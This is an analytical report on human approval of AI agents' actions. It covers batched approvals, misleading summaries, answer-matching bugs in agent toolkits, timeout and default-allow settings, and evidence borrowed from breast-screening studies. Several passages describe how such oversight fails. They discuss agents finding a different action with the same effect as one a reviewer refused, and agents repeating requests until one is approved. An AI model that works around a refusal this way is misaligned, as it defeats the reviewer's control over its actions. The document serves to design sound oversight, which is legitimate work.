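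Citigroup's trading system also generated 284 alerts about orders above $25 million, one for each order that reached it. The desk watching the alerts that morning was covering for another team on leave, and it escalated none of them. A separate monitoring team's software had filtered out all but eight. The trader noticed the error in a risk report at 09:07 and cancelled the orders about three minutes later. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European stocks outside the UK had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the start of trading in the basket. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks in the UK, imposed a further penalty of £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024).

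According to the FCA, a hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have cancelled every order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The London desk added the same limit eleven days after the error. Unlike a better pop-up, a hard limit works without anyone reading a list, but it only catches errors that somebody has foreseen and can express as a number.

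The case differs from agent approvals in an important way because the trader was checking their own work and expected it to be correct, whereas someone reviewing an agent's requests may have no particular expectation. As a single incident, it shows how checking a long list can fail but not how often this happens.

### Details that a summary leaves out

Summarising the 711 lines would make them quicker to read, but it can hide details a reviewer needs. For the 40 maintenance requests, a summary might read "25 clean-ups of temporary files, 8 updates, 4 restarts, 3 old backups removed". This is accurate, but it doesn't name the backups the agent wants to delete, so the reviewer can't check them. The full request, with the file's name and age, would at least have let a suspicious reviewer look further.

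A summary of a batch describes what the requests have in common. A harmful request usually matters because of how it differs from the others, so the summary is likely to omit the detail the reviewer needs. If the agent's own model writes the summary, it will probably also repeat any mistake behind a request, such as describing a needed backup as redundant.

Before the warnings appeared, the Citigroup trader relied on a summary figure on the order screen. It was supposed to show the basket's total value, calculated as the number of units times the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on without checking other fields on the same screen that showed the correct total. One of the 711 warnings also concerned the total value, but because of the same missing price, it showed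 only that the figure could not be found.

Approval screens for agents can also lose details through ordinary software errors. In the OpenAI toolkit, when an agent operates a computer's mouse and keyboard, one approval can cover a sequence of actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking. OpenAI tells developers who build their own screens to read both the newer list of actions and an older field that holds a single action. A screen that reads only the older field could leave out some of what the reviewer is approving.

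### Requests that do harm only in combination

A batch of requests can be dangerous even if each request would be safe on its own. Suppose a database has two good backups, and an agent asks to delete each of them. Either deletion is safe as long as the other backup remains. A reviewer who judges each request separately, however carefully, will approve both and leave the database with no backup.

To catch harm that arises from a combination of requests, the reviewer has to compare them with one another. Forty requests make 780 pairs, and comparing them at 1.5 seconds a pair would take almost 20 minutes. Harm that needs three requests is even harder to find, since there are 9,880 ways to choose three from 40. Instead of checking every combination, people look for requests that concern the same file or account, which works when the connection is visible in the text.

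In a student essay, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that this is a general weakness of current oversight. Users ask for a task, the software checks individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. In Huang's example, a record could contain "forty-seven green lights" from the user without showing where the 47 steps were leading. Approving the requests one by one makes the connection even harder to see, because the earlier ones are no longer on the screen. Batch approval makes the problem worse only if giving a single answer discourages the reviewer from comparing the requests.

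Citigroup's controls had the same gap. The hard limit, which couldn't be overridden, was $2 billion and applied to each order separately. The 291 orders that passed were all under that limit. They averaged about $670 million and totaled $196 billion. Many were large enough to trigger soft warnings individually, but the error was most obvious in the total, which the hard limit didn't cover.

Approving or refusing each call separately can create a harmful combination that the agent never proposed. LangChain demonstrates its approval system with the instruction "Archive old orders, then delete them". The model responds with two calls that need review, one to write the archive file and one to delete the orders from the database. A reviewer could reasonably approve both or refuse both. But a reviewer who dislikes the name of the archive file might refuse that call and approve the deletion, which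 would destroy the orders without saving them.

Approving both calls isn't necessarily safe either. In the sample data, the archive contains one order, but the deletion tool's output shows that it removed 42 rows. These are placeholder values, and LangChain doesn't present them as a mistake, but a real agent could easily produce the same mismatch. The number of deleted rows appears only after the deletion has run. In a safer design, the software would request approval for the deletion only after confirming that the archive step had worked.

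### Answers that reach the wrong request

Batched approvals can also fail even when the reviewer gives a good answer, because the software may apply it to the wrong request. Toolkits differ in how they match answers to requests.

| Toolkit and setting | What the application receives | How the toolkit matches an answer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, "batched" | One list of calls per turn | By position in the list |
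| LangChain, "per-call" | A separate pause for each call | By the pause's ID |
| LangGraph, several pauses in one step | One pause after another | By the order in which the code reaches them |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | One list of pending approvals | By the approval item itself |

Matching by position is the most fragile of these. Suppose a developer sorts the list to put the riskiest request at the top, and sends the decisions back in that order. In the archiving example, the reviewer approves the archive and refuses the deletion. If sorting has swapped the two, LangChain applies each decision to the wrong request, so it deletes the orders and doesn't write the archive, even though the reviewer answered both correctly. An ID prevents this by tying each decision to its request, whatever order the screen shows them in.

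LangGraph, LangChain's system for running agents in steps, has a related weakness. When a person answers a question, LangGraph restarts the whole step and matches the stored answers to the questions by their order. LangChain therefore tells developers not to reorder the questions within a step or skip any of them conditionally. For example, a step might ask whether to issue a refund and then whether to close the customer's account. If the second run skips the refund question because someone has already issued the refund, the "yes" meant for the refund can be applied to the account closure.

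Rules that decide which actions need approval can cause similar problems. A LangChain developer can supply a test, such as one that requires approval only for files outside a certain folder. LangChain runs the test again when the reviewer answers. If the test no longer requires approval, LangChain ignores the answer and runs the action, even if the reviewer refused it. In batched mode, LangChain stops with an error if the result has changed for only some of the actions.

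In per-call mode, tools can run twice when an application sends several answers together. If one answer is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their requests still appear as pending, and a reviewer who answers those requests again will run the tools a second time. This may do no harm with file edits, but with money transfers it could mean paying somebody twice. LangChain advises developers to check the answers before sending them together, or to send them one at a time, which loses some of the convenience of a batch.

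Faults can also occur in the code that connects a toolkit to the screen. Kim (2026), in *@ai-sdk/langchain HITL interrupt fails to match tool calls in dual streamMode*, reported that a connector between LangChain and Vercel's toolkit for web applications failed to match approval requests to the calls behind them, which left orphaned approval cards on the screen. Kim submitted a fix of a few lines and didn't report any damage. Like the warnings in LangChain's documentation, the report shows that mismatches can happen, but not how common they are.

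Approving a batch can also approve requests that don't exist yet. OpenAI's toolkit has an option that keeps a tool approved for the rest of the run. If a developer attaches that option to an "approve all" button for three transfers, a reviewer who thinks they are approving only those three also approves every later transfer in the run, whatever its amount or recipient.

If the list of pending requests updates while a reviewer is working, they can approve a request they haven't seen. Suppose the reviewer has read all 40 overnight requests, and another arrives just before they press the approve button. If the button approves everything pending, it approves the new request too, even though the reviewer hasn't read it. To prevent this, the developer can have the screen send the IDs of the 40 requests it displayed and leave anything newer for a separate answer.

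## When does grouping requests help the reviewer?

Most of these failures come from giving one answer to many requests, a poor display or faulty software. Grouping by itself only changes when the reviewer sees a request and which others appear beside it. This can help by reducing interruptions, making similar requests easier to compare and showing what they add up to. Researchers have studied interruptions, mostly in breast screening, but the other two benefits are supported largely by reasoning.

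### Fewer interruptions

A reviewer who stops other work to answer a request spends time judging it and more time getting back to that work. If judging takes *t* minutes and getting back takes *r*, then *n* requests take *n*(*t* + *r*) minutes when they arrive singly and *nt* + *kr* minutes when they arrive in *k* batches. For example, if judging takes half a minute and getting back takes two minutes, 40 requests take 100 minutes when they arrive singly but 26 minutes in three batches.

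The reviewer could keep the 74 minutes, or still spend 100 minutes on the job and give each request about 2 minutes and 20 seconds instead of 30 seconds. The best argument for batching is that it allows more than four times as much scrutiny in the same working time. These figures are invented, though, and batching doesn't make reviewers spend the saved time on scrutiny.

Breast screening provides the closest thing to a real test of grouping. A specialist examines a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall her for more tests. As with approval requests, nearly all the cases are harmless. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2005 comparison by Burnside and colleagues as evidence that reading mammograms in uninterrupted batches reduces recalls without affecting cancer detection.

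In that comparison, radiologists at a busy practice first read 7,984 mammograms amid interruptions from phone calls, procedures and other patients' scans. They then read another 1,538 in batches, during time set aside without interruptions. The recall rate fell from 20.1% to 16.2%. Radiologists found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations before the change and 7.2 after it, but that difference could easily be chance. With only about 45 cancers found before and 11 after, the comparison could have missed a modest loss in detection. Other things may have changed at the practice over the same two years. Even before the change, the radiologists weren't reading while patients waited, so the improvement may have come more from the lack of interruptions than from the grouping.

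Later comparisons disagree about the size of the benefit. AuntMinnie's *COVID-19 shows that offline mammography reading reduces recall rates* reports that when a Boston hospital switched from live reading to batches during the pandemic, recalls fell and cancer detection stayed about the same. The biggest changes were among radiologists who had flagged the most women before. *Impact of Immediate Interpretation of Screening Tomosynthesis Mammography on Performance Metrics*, which covers a three-dimensional form of mammography, reports no difference in recalls or detection after adjusting for the women's characteristics. At best, batch reading produced fewer false alarms, and none of these comparisons established that it finds more cancers.

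Outside medicine, *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised field experiment with 237 people. An app delivered their phone notifications as usual, in batches at predictable times, or not at all, and participants filled in daily diary surveys. The researchers' summary, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, reports that three batches a day improved attention and made people feel happier, more productive and less stressed.

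These results concern how people felt, and the experiment didn't test whether they made better decisions about the notifications. Many notifications also need no answer, whereas an agent may be waiting for an approval. If requests arrive evenly over a nine-hour day and the reviewer sees a batch every three hours, the average wait is an hour and a half. With a one-hour timeout, two-thirds of the requests would expire before the reviewer saw them.

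### Reading a long batch

Batching would help less if the reviewer's attention faded on the way down the list. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, in batches of around 35. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested for such a decline in this setting. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. If attention faded towards the end, readers working in opposite orders would be least attentive to different women's mammograms, and each could catch what the other missed.

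The trial covered 46 screening centres, 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. Recall rates were almost identical too. Readers didn't follow the assigned arrangement for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, which would have weakened any effect slightly.

The researchers then looked at individual readers, an analysis they hadn't planned. A reader's odds of detecting a cancer were nearly the same in the 40th case as in the first, while the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over those 40 cases. The trial shows that skilled people can get through a few dozen similar cases without missing more, but it doesn't show that batching is better than reading cases one at a time, because everyone in the trial read in batches.

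*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) further analysed the trial's data, following readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Detection held steady, while the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per case from 74 seconds to 55. The pattern was the same whichever end of the batch readers started from, so easier cases at the end can't explain it. The paper recommends letting readers work without interruption for as long as they choose.

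Norwegian data are less encouraging. Backmann and colleagues analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists and estimated how performance changed with a case's position in the batch.

| Position in the batch | Share of cancers flagged | Share of healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% |
| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% |

The study counted a cancer as missed only if the second radiologist caught it, so the true detection rates were lower than reported. It also compared cases early and late in a batch without randomly assigning their positions.

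The 2024 paper suggests that readers may need stronger signs to flag cases as they read more of them, which would fit the results in both countries. English readers flagged so many women at first that becoming stricter mostly removed false alarms. In Norway, the same shift may also have led readers to miss some cancers.

This matters for approval requests because reviewers may already refuse very few of them. The English readers initially wanted to recall about 64 women in every 1,000, but fewer than 9 in 1,000 turned out to have cancer, so most of those recalls would have been false alarms. A reviewer who approves nearly everything raises few false alarms, so becoming even less inclined to refuse as a batch goes on could mainly let more harmful requests through.

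### What carries over from radiology

Breast screening gives batch reading unusually good conditions, and an approval queue has only some of them.

| Breast screening in England | Approval requests from agents |
|---|---|
| Readers are accredited, examine at least 5,000 cases a year and take an annual test | The reviewer is often whoever started the agent |
| Every case has the same four views and raises the same question | One list can mix file edits, restarts and payments |
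| Readers set their own pace and largely choose their breaks | A company can set time aside, but waiting agents add pressure |
| Each woman gets a separate decision | The software can require this, or offer "approve all" |
| Two people examine each case, and others settle disagreements | Usually one person decides |
| Biopsies and cancer records later reveal many mistakes | A refused action never shows whether it would have done harm |

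A company can copy the separate decisions and the protected time fairly easily, since they take only software and scheduling. It can also sort the items to make them more uniform. Training is harder because reviewers need to learn which past approvals were mistakes, and somebody has to investigate the results to find out. The company can also add a second reviewer, but that doubles the work.

A mammogram also contains most of the information the reader needs to decide, which a raw command often doesn't. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues caution against assuming that their results apply to other tasks. They think the same pattern is most likely to appear in self-paced radiology and pathology work, which is very different from approving shell commands.

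### Comparing requests and adding them up

Suppose an agent submits 30 taxi fares for approval, one of $180 and the rest between $20 and $45. When the reviewer sees them all together, the $180 fare stands out immediately. If the fares arrive one at a time, the reviewer might approve it without question, since some taxi rides cost that much. To notice that it's unusual, the reviewer has to remember the earlier amounts, and there may be none if the $180 fare comes first.

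The English readers' behaviour gives this idea some indirect support. Their recall rate fell fastest at the start of a session, from 4.66% to 3.99% over the first 40 cases, and rose again after breaks. They may have been reminding themselves what an ordinary case looks like, but they may equally have been settling into a faster pace, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Comparison works only if the screen shows the difference that matters. For the overnight backups, the list would need a column with the date of the newest copy known to restore properly. Comparison also fails when every item has the same fault. If an agent converts a whole month of invoices at the wrong exchange rate, the amounts look consistent with one another.

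A total can expose that kind of error, because the reviewer may know roughly what a month of invoices should come to. It can also expose harm that builds up from small steps. Suppose an agent proposes 60 payments of $95 to a new supplier. Each looks like a minor purchase, but together they come to $5,700. A batch screen can group the payments by recipient and show the total, which someone reviewing requests one at a time would have to add up from memory.

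Totals are less useful when the harm doesn't depend on quantity, as when an agent reads the customer list and then connects to an outside server. Seeing both requests in one list helps only if the reviewer notices that together they could leak the customer list.

The related requests must also fall into the same batch. If the agent makes ten of the $95 payments each day, no batch contains more than $950 of them. The reviewer would need to see a running total over a longer period, such as everything paid to that supplier in the past month. Software can show the same total beside a single request, so only part of this advantage comes from batching.

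### Approving a plan

A reviewer who approves a plan is approving a batch of actions that the agent hasn't written yet. For example, the reviewer might see "copy the customer table, change its format, check the new version, delete the old one" and allow the whole job with one answer. The plan shows the order of the steps and what each is for, which a single command rarely does. Refusing at this stage also wastes little effort, because the agent hasn't started the job. However, the reviewer approves only a description, and the agent still has to choose the exact commands.

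According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A user may reject a safe plan because it takes the wrong approach, leaves something out or does more than they wanted, or because they realise, on reading it, that they described the task badly. Anthropic doesn't give the reasons for the rejections or say how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, so we can't tell from these figures whether people catch more danger when they review plans.

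A plan also contains more to object to. If users were equally ready to object to each action in a plan as they are to a single request, and their objections were independent, they would reject a plan of 16 actions

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of the time. Real objections aren't independent, so this is no estimate of how long the plans were. It shows that the gap could arise even if people examined each step of a plan no more critically than they examine a single command. A fair test would hide a known dangerous step in some plans and the same step in some single requests, then count how often reviewers refused each.

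Some evidence suggests that planning with an agent doesn't teach people when to rely on it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He and colleagues, 2025) that involving users in planning did not help them trust the agent appropriately, that is, accept its work when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

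Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, ran three studies on how people check an agent's trace, the record of its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web, lets the user edit its plan and asks before taking an irreversible action. Participants mostly judged results, so the studies didn't test approval requests, but they do show how a sensible-looking plan can mislead.

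In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, in six cases, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Reviewing the plan beforehand wouldn't have revealed the guess, because the agent guessed only after its search failed.

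The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this in 39% of cases when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and in 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between displays, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a plan, like the flowchart, shows a sequence of steps without the details where the error may lie.

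For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence in the trace. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it, compared with 35 of 48 using a version of the standard display. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants who found an error did so faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6, although the size of that difference is very uncertain with so few cases.

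These results suggest using plan approval for the general approach and separate approval for risky steps. The software could let the agent carry out routine actions that match the plan, but require approval for any action that is irreversible or outside the plan. If the agent revises the plan, the reviewer should see what has changed, because they agreed only to the earlier version. Some participants in the first study asked for this.

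### What a usable batch looks like

A useful batch contains requests that need the same check. Grouping requests this way works better than grouping them by arrival time or by the agent's turn, because the reviewer knows what to look for. For example, a reviewer can go through 25 deletions of temporary files, asking each time whether anything still uses the file. If payments and restarts are mixed in, the reviewer has to keep switching questions.

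Unusual requests should appear alone, outside the batch. A request might qualify because the action can't be undone, the amount is far outside the normal range, or the recipient is new. Something similar seems to happen informally in Norwegian breast screening. Radiologists read 5,577 mammograms singly, with a gap of at least 15 minutes on either side, and correctly flagged cancer in 266 of them (47.7 per 1,000), compared with 3.6 per 1,000 in batches of more than 120. Backmann et al. think colleagues sometimes alerted radiologists to suspicious cases before the radiologists read them.

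The Norwegian researchers also point out that taking out suspicious cases leaves fewer cancers among the rest, which strengthens the prevalence effect. Likewise, the better software is at picking out dangerous approval requests, the less a reviewer would expect to find in the remaining ones. Picking out the dangerous requests is still worthwhile if they get a more careful look, but the software shouldn't describe the remaining batch as safe.

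The top of the screen should show what the batch would do in total, such as how many files it would delete, how much money it would move and to whom, and whether anyone could reverse it. Ordinary software should calculate these figures from the requests themselves, not from the agent's account of its work. The summary should give facts the reviewer can check, such as "25 files, all in the temporary folder, no copies kept", rather than a reassuring label like "25 safe clean-ups", which makes it easy to move on without checking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks in their new display, some of them wrong, contributed to people's misplaced confidence.

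Each request also needs its own verdict, as each woman has in breast screening. The reviewer should be able to leave a doubtful request open while looking into it. Besides approve and reject, a third button could let the reviewer propose a change. Several participants in the first trace-checking study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent stopped to ask.

Finally, a batch needs a maximum size. Recommendations in radiology vary. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* gives a range of 40 to 100 scans per sitting, Backmann and colleagues suggest about 60 to 70, and the English researchers would allow up to 200. Time is probably a better guide than the number of items. At the 20 to 30 seconds per case that the Norwegian researchers assume, 60 to 70 cases take between 20 and 35 minutes. If each approval request takes two minutes to check, a reviewer can check only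 10 to 17 in the same time. No one has established that this is the right length for reviewing agents' requests, but it is a more sensible starting point than letting the number of waiting requests set the batch size.

These rules would group 37 of the 40 overnight maintenance requests into one batch of 25 clean-ups, one of 8 updates and one of 4 restarts. The three backup deletions would appear separately because nobody can undo them. The reviewer would see six screens instead of being interrupted 40 times. They would still need to see the date of the newest working copy to spot the harmful deletion.

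## What do agents do when a request gets no answer?

The reviewer will see those six screens in the morning only if the requests are still open. Some products would refuse all 40 within minutes, others would hold them until the reviewer answered, and at least one could carry them out without approval, depending on its settings.

### How long products wait

Companies publish their timeout settings in documentation for developers. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* covers the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Anthropic's models. *Exec approvals advanced* gives the timeout for OpenClaw, an assistant that runs commands on its owner's computer and can ask for approval through chat apps. elbruno (2026) published sample code for Microsoft's Agent Framework after someone at a live coding session asked what happens when a user doesn't answer.

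*Require human approval for agent tool calls* is an administrators' guide from Permit, which sells a gateway that checks agents' tool calls before passing them on. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* covers agents that act on data from equipment such as production lines. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, last updated in October 2026, and *Approvals*, from a small project called Fabric Harness, deal with tasks that may pause for days.

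| Product | How long a request stays open | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | No limit | The agent keeps waiting |
| OpenClaw | 30 minutes (default) | The command doesn't run |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Five prompts of 5 seconds each (sample code) | The action doesn't run |
| Permit's gateway | 5 minutes (default), up to an hour with extensions | The action doesn't run |
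| HiveMQ, "supervised" actions | 5 minutes (default) | The action runs |
| HiveMQ, "controlled" actions | 10 minutes (sample settings) | The action doesn't run |
| Temporal | 5 minutes (sample code) | The task ends without the action |
| Fabric Harness | 24 hours (sample code) | The action doesn't run |
| Cloudflare | 7 days (sample code) | The task stops with an error |

The sample values are weak evidence of what companies use in practice. The Microsoft sample's five-second timeout suited a live demonstration, and Temporal's system can hold a request indefinitely without using computing power.

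In the Claude Agent SDK, the agent stays paused until the application answers or cancels the whole job. A program can't always keep running that long, so a developer can "defer" the request. The program then exits and resumes from the saved session later.

Other software can impose a limit that the developer didn't choose. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents, ends a session after 15 minutes if the code that waits for a reviewer blocks the service's health checks. A developer who doesn't know this may believe that requests stay open for days.

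AWS calls an approval process with no timeout or escalation path an anti-pattern, because the agent stalls whenever the reviewer is away. It recommends alerting a second reviewer, escalating to management or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the operation. For agents built on its Bedrock Agents service, though, application developers have to add the timeout themselves.

OpenClaw treats a request that nobody answers differently from one that can't reach anyone. The 30-minute timeout applies to requests waiting for an answer. If no screen or chat app can accept the request, a setting called "askFallback" applies instead. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (documentation for version 2026.6.9), this setting can block the command, allow it only if it is on an approved list, or allow it regardless. The default is to block it. Fallbacks like this need careful testing. GitLab's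 *GHSA-q2gc-xjqw-qp89* (2026) records a flaw, fixed in April, in which OpenClaw's fallback after a timeout could run commands that should have needed explicit approval.

HiveMQ is the clearest example of default-allow. A new HiveMQ agent asks for no approvals. If the developer makes an action "supervised", the agent asks first, but goes ahead if no one answers within five minutes, unless the developer has set it to cancel the action or skip it until the agent's next cycle. HiveMQ recommends the supervised setting for reversible actions, such as adjusting an alert threshold.

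HiveMQ's documentation recommends the "controlled" setting, under which the agent acts only after explicit approval, for deleting records or stopping a production line. But developers can choose any timeout action for controlled requests, and the built-in default is "Continue" when no other setting exists. A developer who wants silence to block an action should therefore select "reject" explicitly, as HiveMQ's examples do.

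The wording of a request matters more under default-allow, because a reviewer who misunderstands it loses the chance to object. In HiveMQ's sample request for a supervised change, the agent begins with "I adjusted the threshold" and asks whether this was appropriate, although it hasn't made the change yet. A reviewer could easily mistake this for a report on finished work and leave it for later. It would be clearer to write that the threshold will change at 14:05 unless someone objects.

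A short timeout also works only if someone hears about the request. Unless an administrator has set up email or Slack alerts, Permit's gateway sends no notifications outside its own dashboard. A reviewer can extend the timeout by five minutes at a time, but the button for this appears only in the last 60 seconds, so it helps reviewers who are already looking at the request and need more time.

For hours when nobody is at work, HiveMQ suggests alerting someone on call, running the agent only during staffed hours, or using a short timeout with "Continue". It limits the last option to actions that are acceptable to run without approval. Fabric Harness similarly lets developers choose between "fail", "assume-rejected" and "assume-approved" for when approval is unavailable.

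### A developer's comparison of ten agent programs

Waiting indefinitely for an answer may be common in programs that people use at their own desks. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the decisions behind agent harnesses, the programs that run a model's tool calls, check permissions and show the user what is happening. It draws on Joshi's experience building a desktop harness called Crewroom and testing ten others by hand. Each of the paper's 30 "cards" sets out one decision, the options, a rule that a builder can test, and cases that break the rule.

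The card on approval requests lists three ways a harness can handle waiting. It can refuse the action after a timeout, which keeps the work moving but makes the decision for the person. It can wait indefinitely, which leaves the decision to the person but may stall the work. It can also wait indefinitely and send one reminder.

Joshi's rule forbids a running harness from ever answering a request automatically. This excludes the card's first option, although the paper presents its rules as holding whichever option a builder picks. The rule is easier to defend as a design preference than as a requirement for every harness. AWS's advice conflicts with this rule, but it mostly concerns agents that run on servers, where the reviewer may be someone other than the person who started the task.

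Joshi could see what happened to unanswered requests in five of the ten other harnesses, and four of those five waited without a time limit. The evidence is weak because it comes from one person's notes, which didn't record versions or dates, and the paper doesn't name the harnesses. Joshi describes the observations as recollection, not a record that others can check. At least one major toolkit, the Claude Agent SDK, waits without a limit, but observations of five unnamed programs can't establish how common this is.

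### Runs that nobody is watching

Waiting without a limit makes sense only if someone will eventually answer. Many runs begin with no person present, because a schedule, another program or another agent started them. Joshi therefore separates watched runs, in which a person can answer questions, from unwatched ones. In an unwatched run, the system should immediately refuse any action that needs a person's approval and tell the model that nobody is there.

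This fits with the rule against automatic answers because the harness never sends the request in an unwatched run. Instead, the model gets an immediate refusal and can go on with other work. Joshi describes one set of permissions for such runs that lets the agent edit files in its project and run read-only commands, but refuses any action that would otherwise need approval.

Each time a run starts, the harness decides whether to count it as watched, and does so only if a message that started the run is marked as typed by a person. Marking whole conversations would be simpler, but one afternoon message would then make every scheduled job in the conversation look supervised, including those that run at three in the morning. The harness's own messages, such as a notice that a usage limit has reset, normally don't carry a person's authority.

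A schedule presumably starts the 40 overnight maintenance jobs, so this rule would refuse all of them immediately. A one-hour timeout that ends in refusal would have the same outcome, but under this rule the agent could list the refused jobs before anyone arrived, instead of waiting an hour for each one. To get the routine jobs done, the company would have to write rules that allow them in advance. Joshi says the drawback of this approach is that people have to redesign automated jobs so that they can run without asking.

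The mark shows who started a run, but not whether that person is still there. If a developer gives an agent a long job at six in the evening and then goes home, the run still counts as watched. If the agent asks for permission at ten past six, the job may stall until morning. A reminder would help only if it reached the developer at home.

Requests can also go unnoticed in a watched run. An agent may start helper agents to do parts of a task, and Joshi lists cases where nobody saw a helper's request for approval, or where the screen showed a helper as failed when it was waiting for approval. Joshi labels the main rules for unwatched runs "Believed", meaning that no complete test had confirmed them when the paper was written.

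### What the agent is told

When a request times out, the agent learns nothing about whether the action was a good idea, whereas a refusal means that a person didn't want it. The agent should respond differently to each, but it can do so only if the software's message makes clear which one happened.

Permit's gateway sends the agent different messages for refusals and timeouts. The refusal message includes the administrator's reason and a suggestion to contact the administrator if the refusal seems wrong. The timeout message states that the request "timed out after 5m without a response" and that the agent can retry later.

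If an agent reads "denied" after a timeout, it may abandon a useful job or report that the user turned down an action the user never saw. An agent that reads "timed out" after a refusal may keep asking for something the reviewer has already rejected.

Code can easily confuse an unanswered request with a refusal. With the Claude Agent SDK, the developer writes the explanation that Claude receives. Anthropic's basic example sends "User denied this action" for any answer except "y". If a developer added a timeout to that code and reused the message, Claude would receive a report of a refusal when nobody had answered. Fabric Harness's sample has a similar weakness, because its error message reads "rejected" whenever an unapproved request comes back without a reason. By contrast, elbruno's code returns one explanation when the user types "n" and another after five unanswered or invalid attempts.

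The distinction also matters for record-keeping. Permit's history page lists requests as approved, rejected, timed out or cancelled, so an administrator can count how often nobody answered. Cloudflare's sample log doesn't allow this. HiveMQ recommends rejection on timeout for actions that need a recorded human decision, reasoning that the record then contains a refusal. But a refusal caused by a timeout isn't a human decision, and a record that doesn't separate timeouts from human refusals would suggest more human oversight than took place.

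OpenClaw treats an expired request as a final denial and doesn't wake the agent to report it. When a person denies a command, OpenClaw posts a message in the main agent's session saying that the command didn't run, so that the agent can stop waiting. It doesn't post these messages to subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts, so a subagent whose work depends on the command would need another way to learn that it didn't run.

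Joshi recommends that every refusal message name its source, which might be a person, a rule, a safety check or the absence of anyone to ask. The message should also say that the action did not happen. According to Joshi, agents are more likely to retry or look for a workaround if the message is just "denied" or omits that nobody was there to answer.

Reviewers often want an agent to try another route after a refusal. Anthropic tells developers that Claude may change its approach when a request is denied, and gives the example of a user who doesn't want files deleted but would accept a compressed archive. But the agent may also find a different action with the same effect as the one the reviewer refused. If the approval rules check only the wording of a command, that action may run without review.

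Clearer messages may make this less likely, but Joshi has no measurements of how much they help, and leaves open whether models retry refused actions in another form. The paper recommends explicitly forbidding workarounds when a fixed rule caused the refusal. A message can only discourage workarounds, though, and preventing them requires rules that cover the effect the reviewer wanted to avoid, such as losing the files, however the agent tries to cause it.

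### Asking again

An agent can reasonably ask again after a timeout, because nobody has made a decision. But if requests expire after five minutes and the agent immediately repeats each one, a single action can produce 60 requests between midnight and five in the morning. Software could avoid this by holding the action until a reviewer is active and then asking once.

Repeating a request after a person has refused it puts pressure on the reviewer. In Yan's experiment, people who judged requests one at a time approved about 40% of those that went beyond the task. If each answer were independent of the last, an agent that asked for the same thing up to three times would get it

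1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

of the time. People remember what they have just refused, so the real figure would probably be lower. But as one approval is all the agent needs, every extra attempt gives a bad request another chance.

The sample by elbruno handles this by extending a refusal to everything else the agent requests while working on the same user prompt. It also limits how many rounds of requests the agent can make. This stops an agent from wearing the user down, but the code treats silence the same way as a refusal. If the user steps away and misses all five approval prompts, which takes 25 seconds, the code refuses every later request for that user prompt, including unrelated ones that were already waiting.

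A narrower rule would make a person's refusal final for that action but let the agent try a second time if a request got no answer. Joshi also suggests ending the agent's turn after several refusals, but doesn't specify how many, because a low limit would cut off legitimate alternatives.

### Approvals that come too late

The longer a request waits, the more likely something relevant has changed. Suppose at 1:00 an agent asks to delete a month-old backup. Newer copies exist and all work, so the request is sensible. At 3:00 a disk fault corrupts the newer copies. At 9:00 the reviewer reads the request, sees that the agent confirmed that the newer copies worked, and approves it. The deletion destroys the only good backup, although the agent was right when it asked and the reviewer read carefully.

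This is a stale approval: the person agrees to an action on the basis of facts that are no longer true. If changes that would make a request wrong happen at random, on average once every *T* hours, the chance that at least one has happened after *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

If one such change happens a day on average, the chance that a request is stale when it is answered is 0.3% after five minutes, about 2% after 30 minutes, 28% after eight hours and 99.9% after seven days. The rate is invented, and it would be far lower for many actions. For example, an expense claim changes little in a week.

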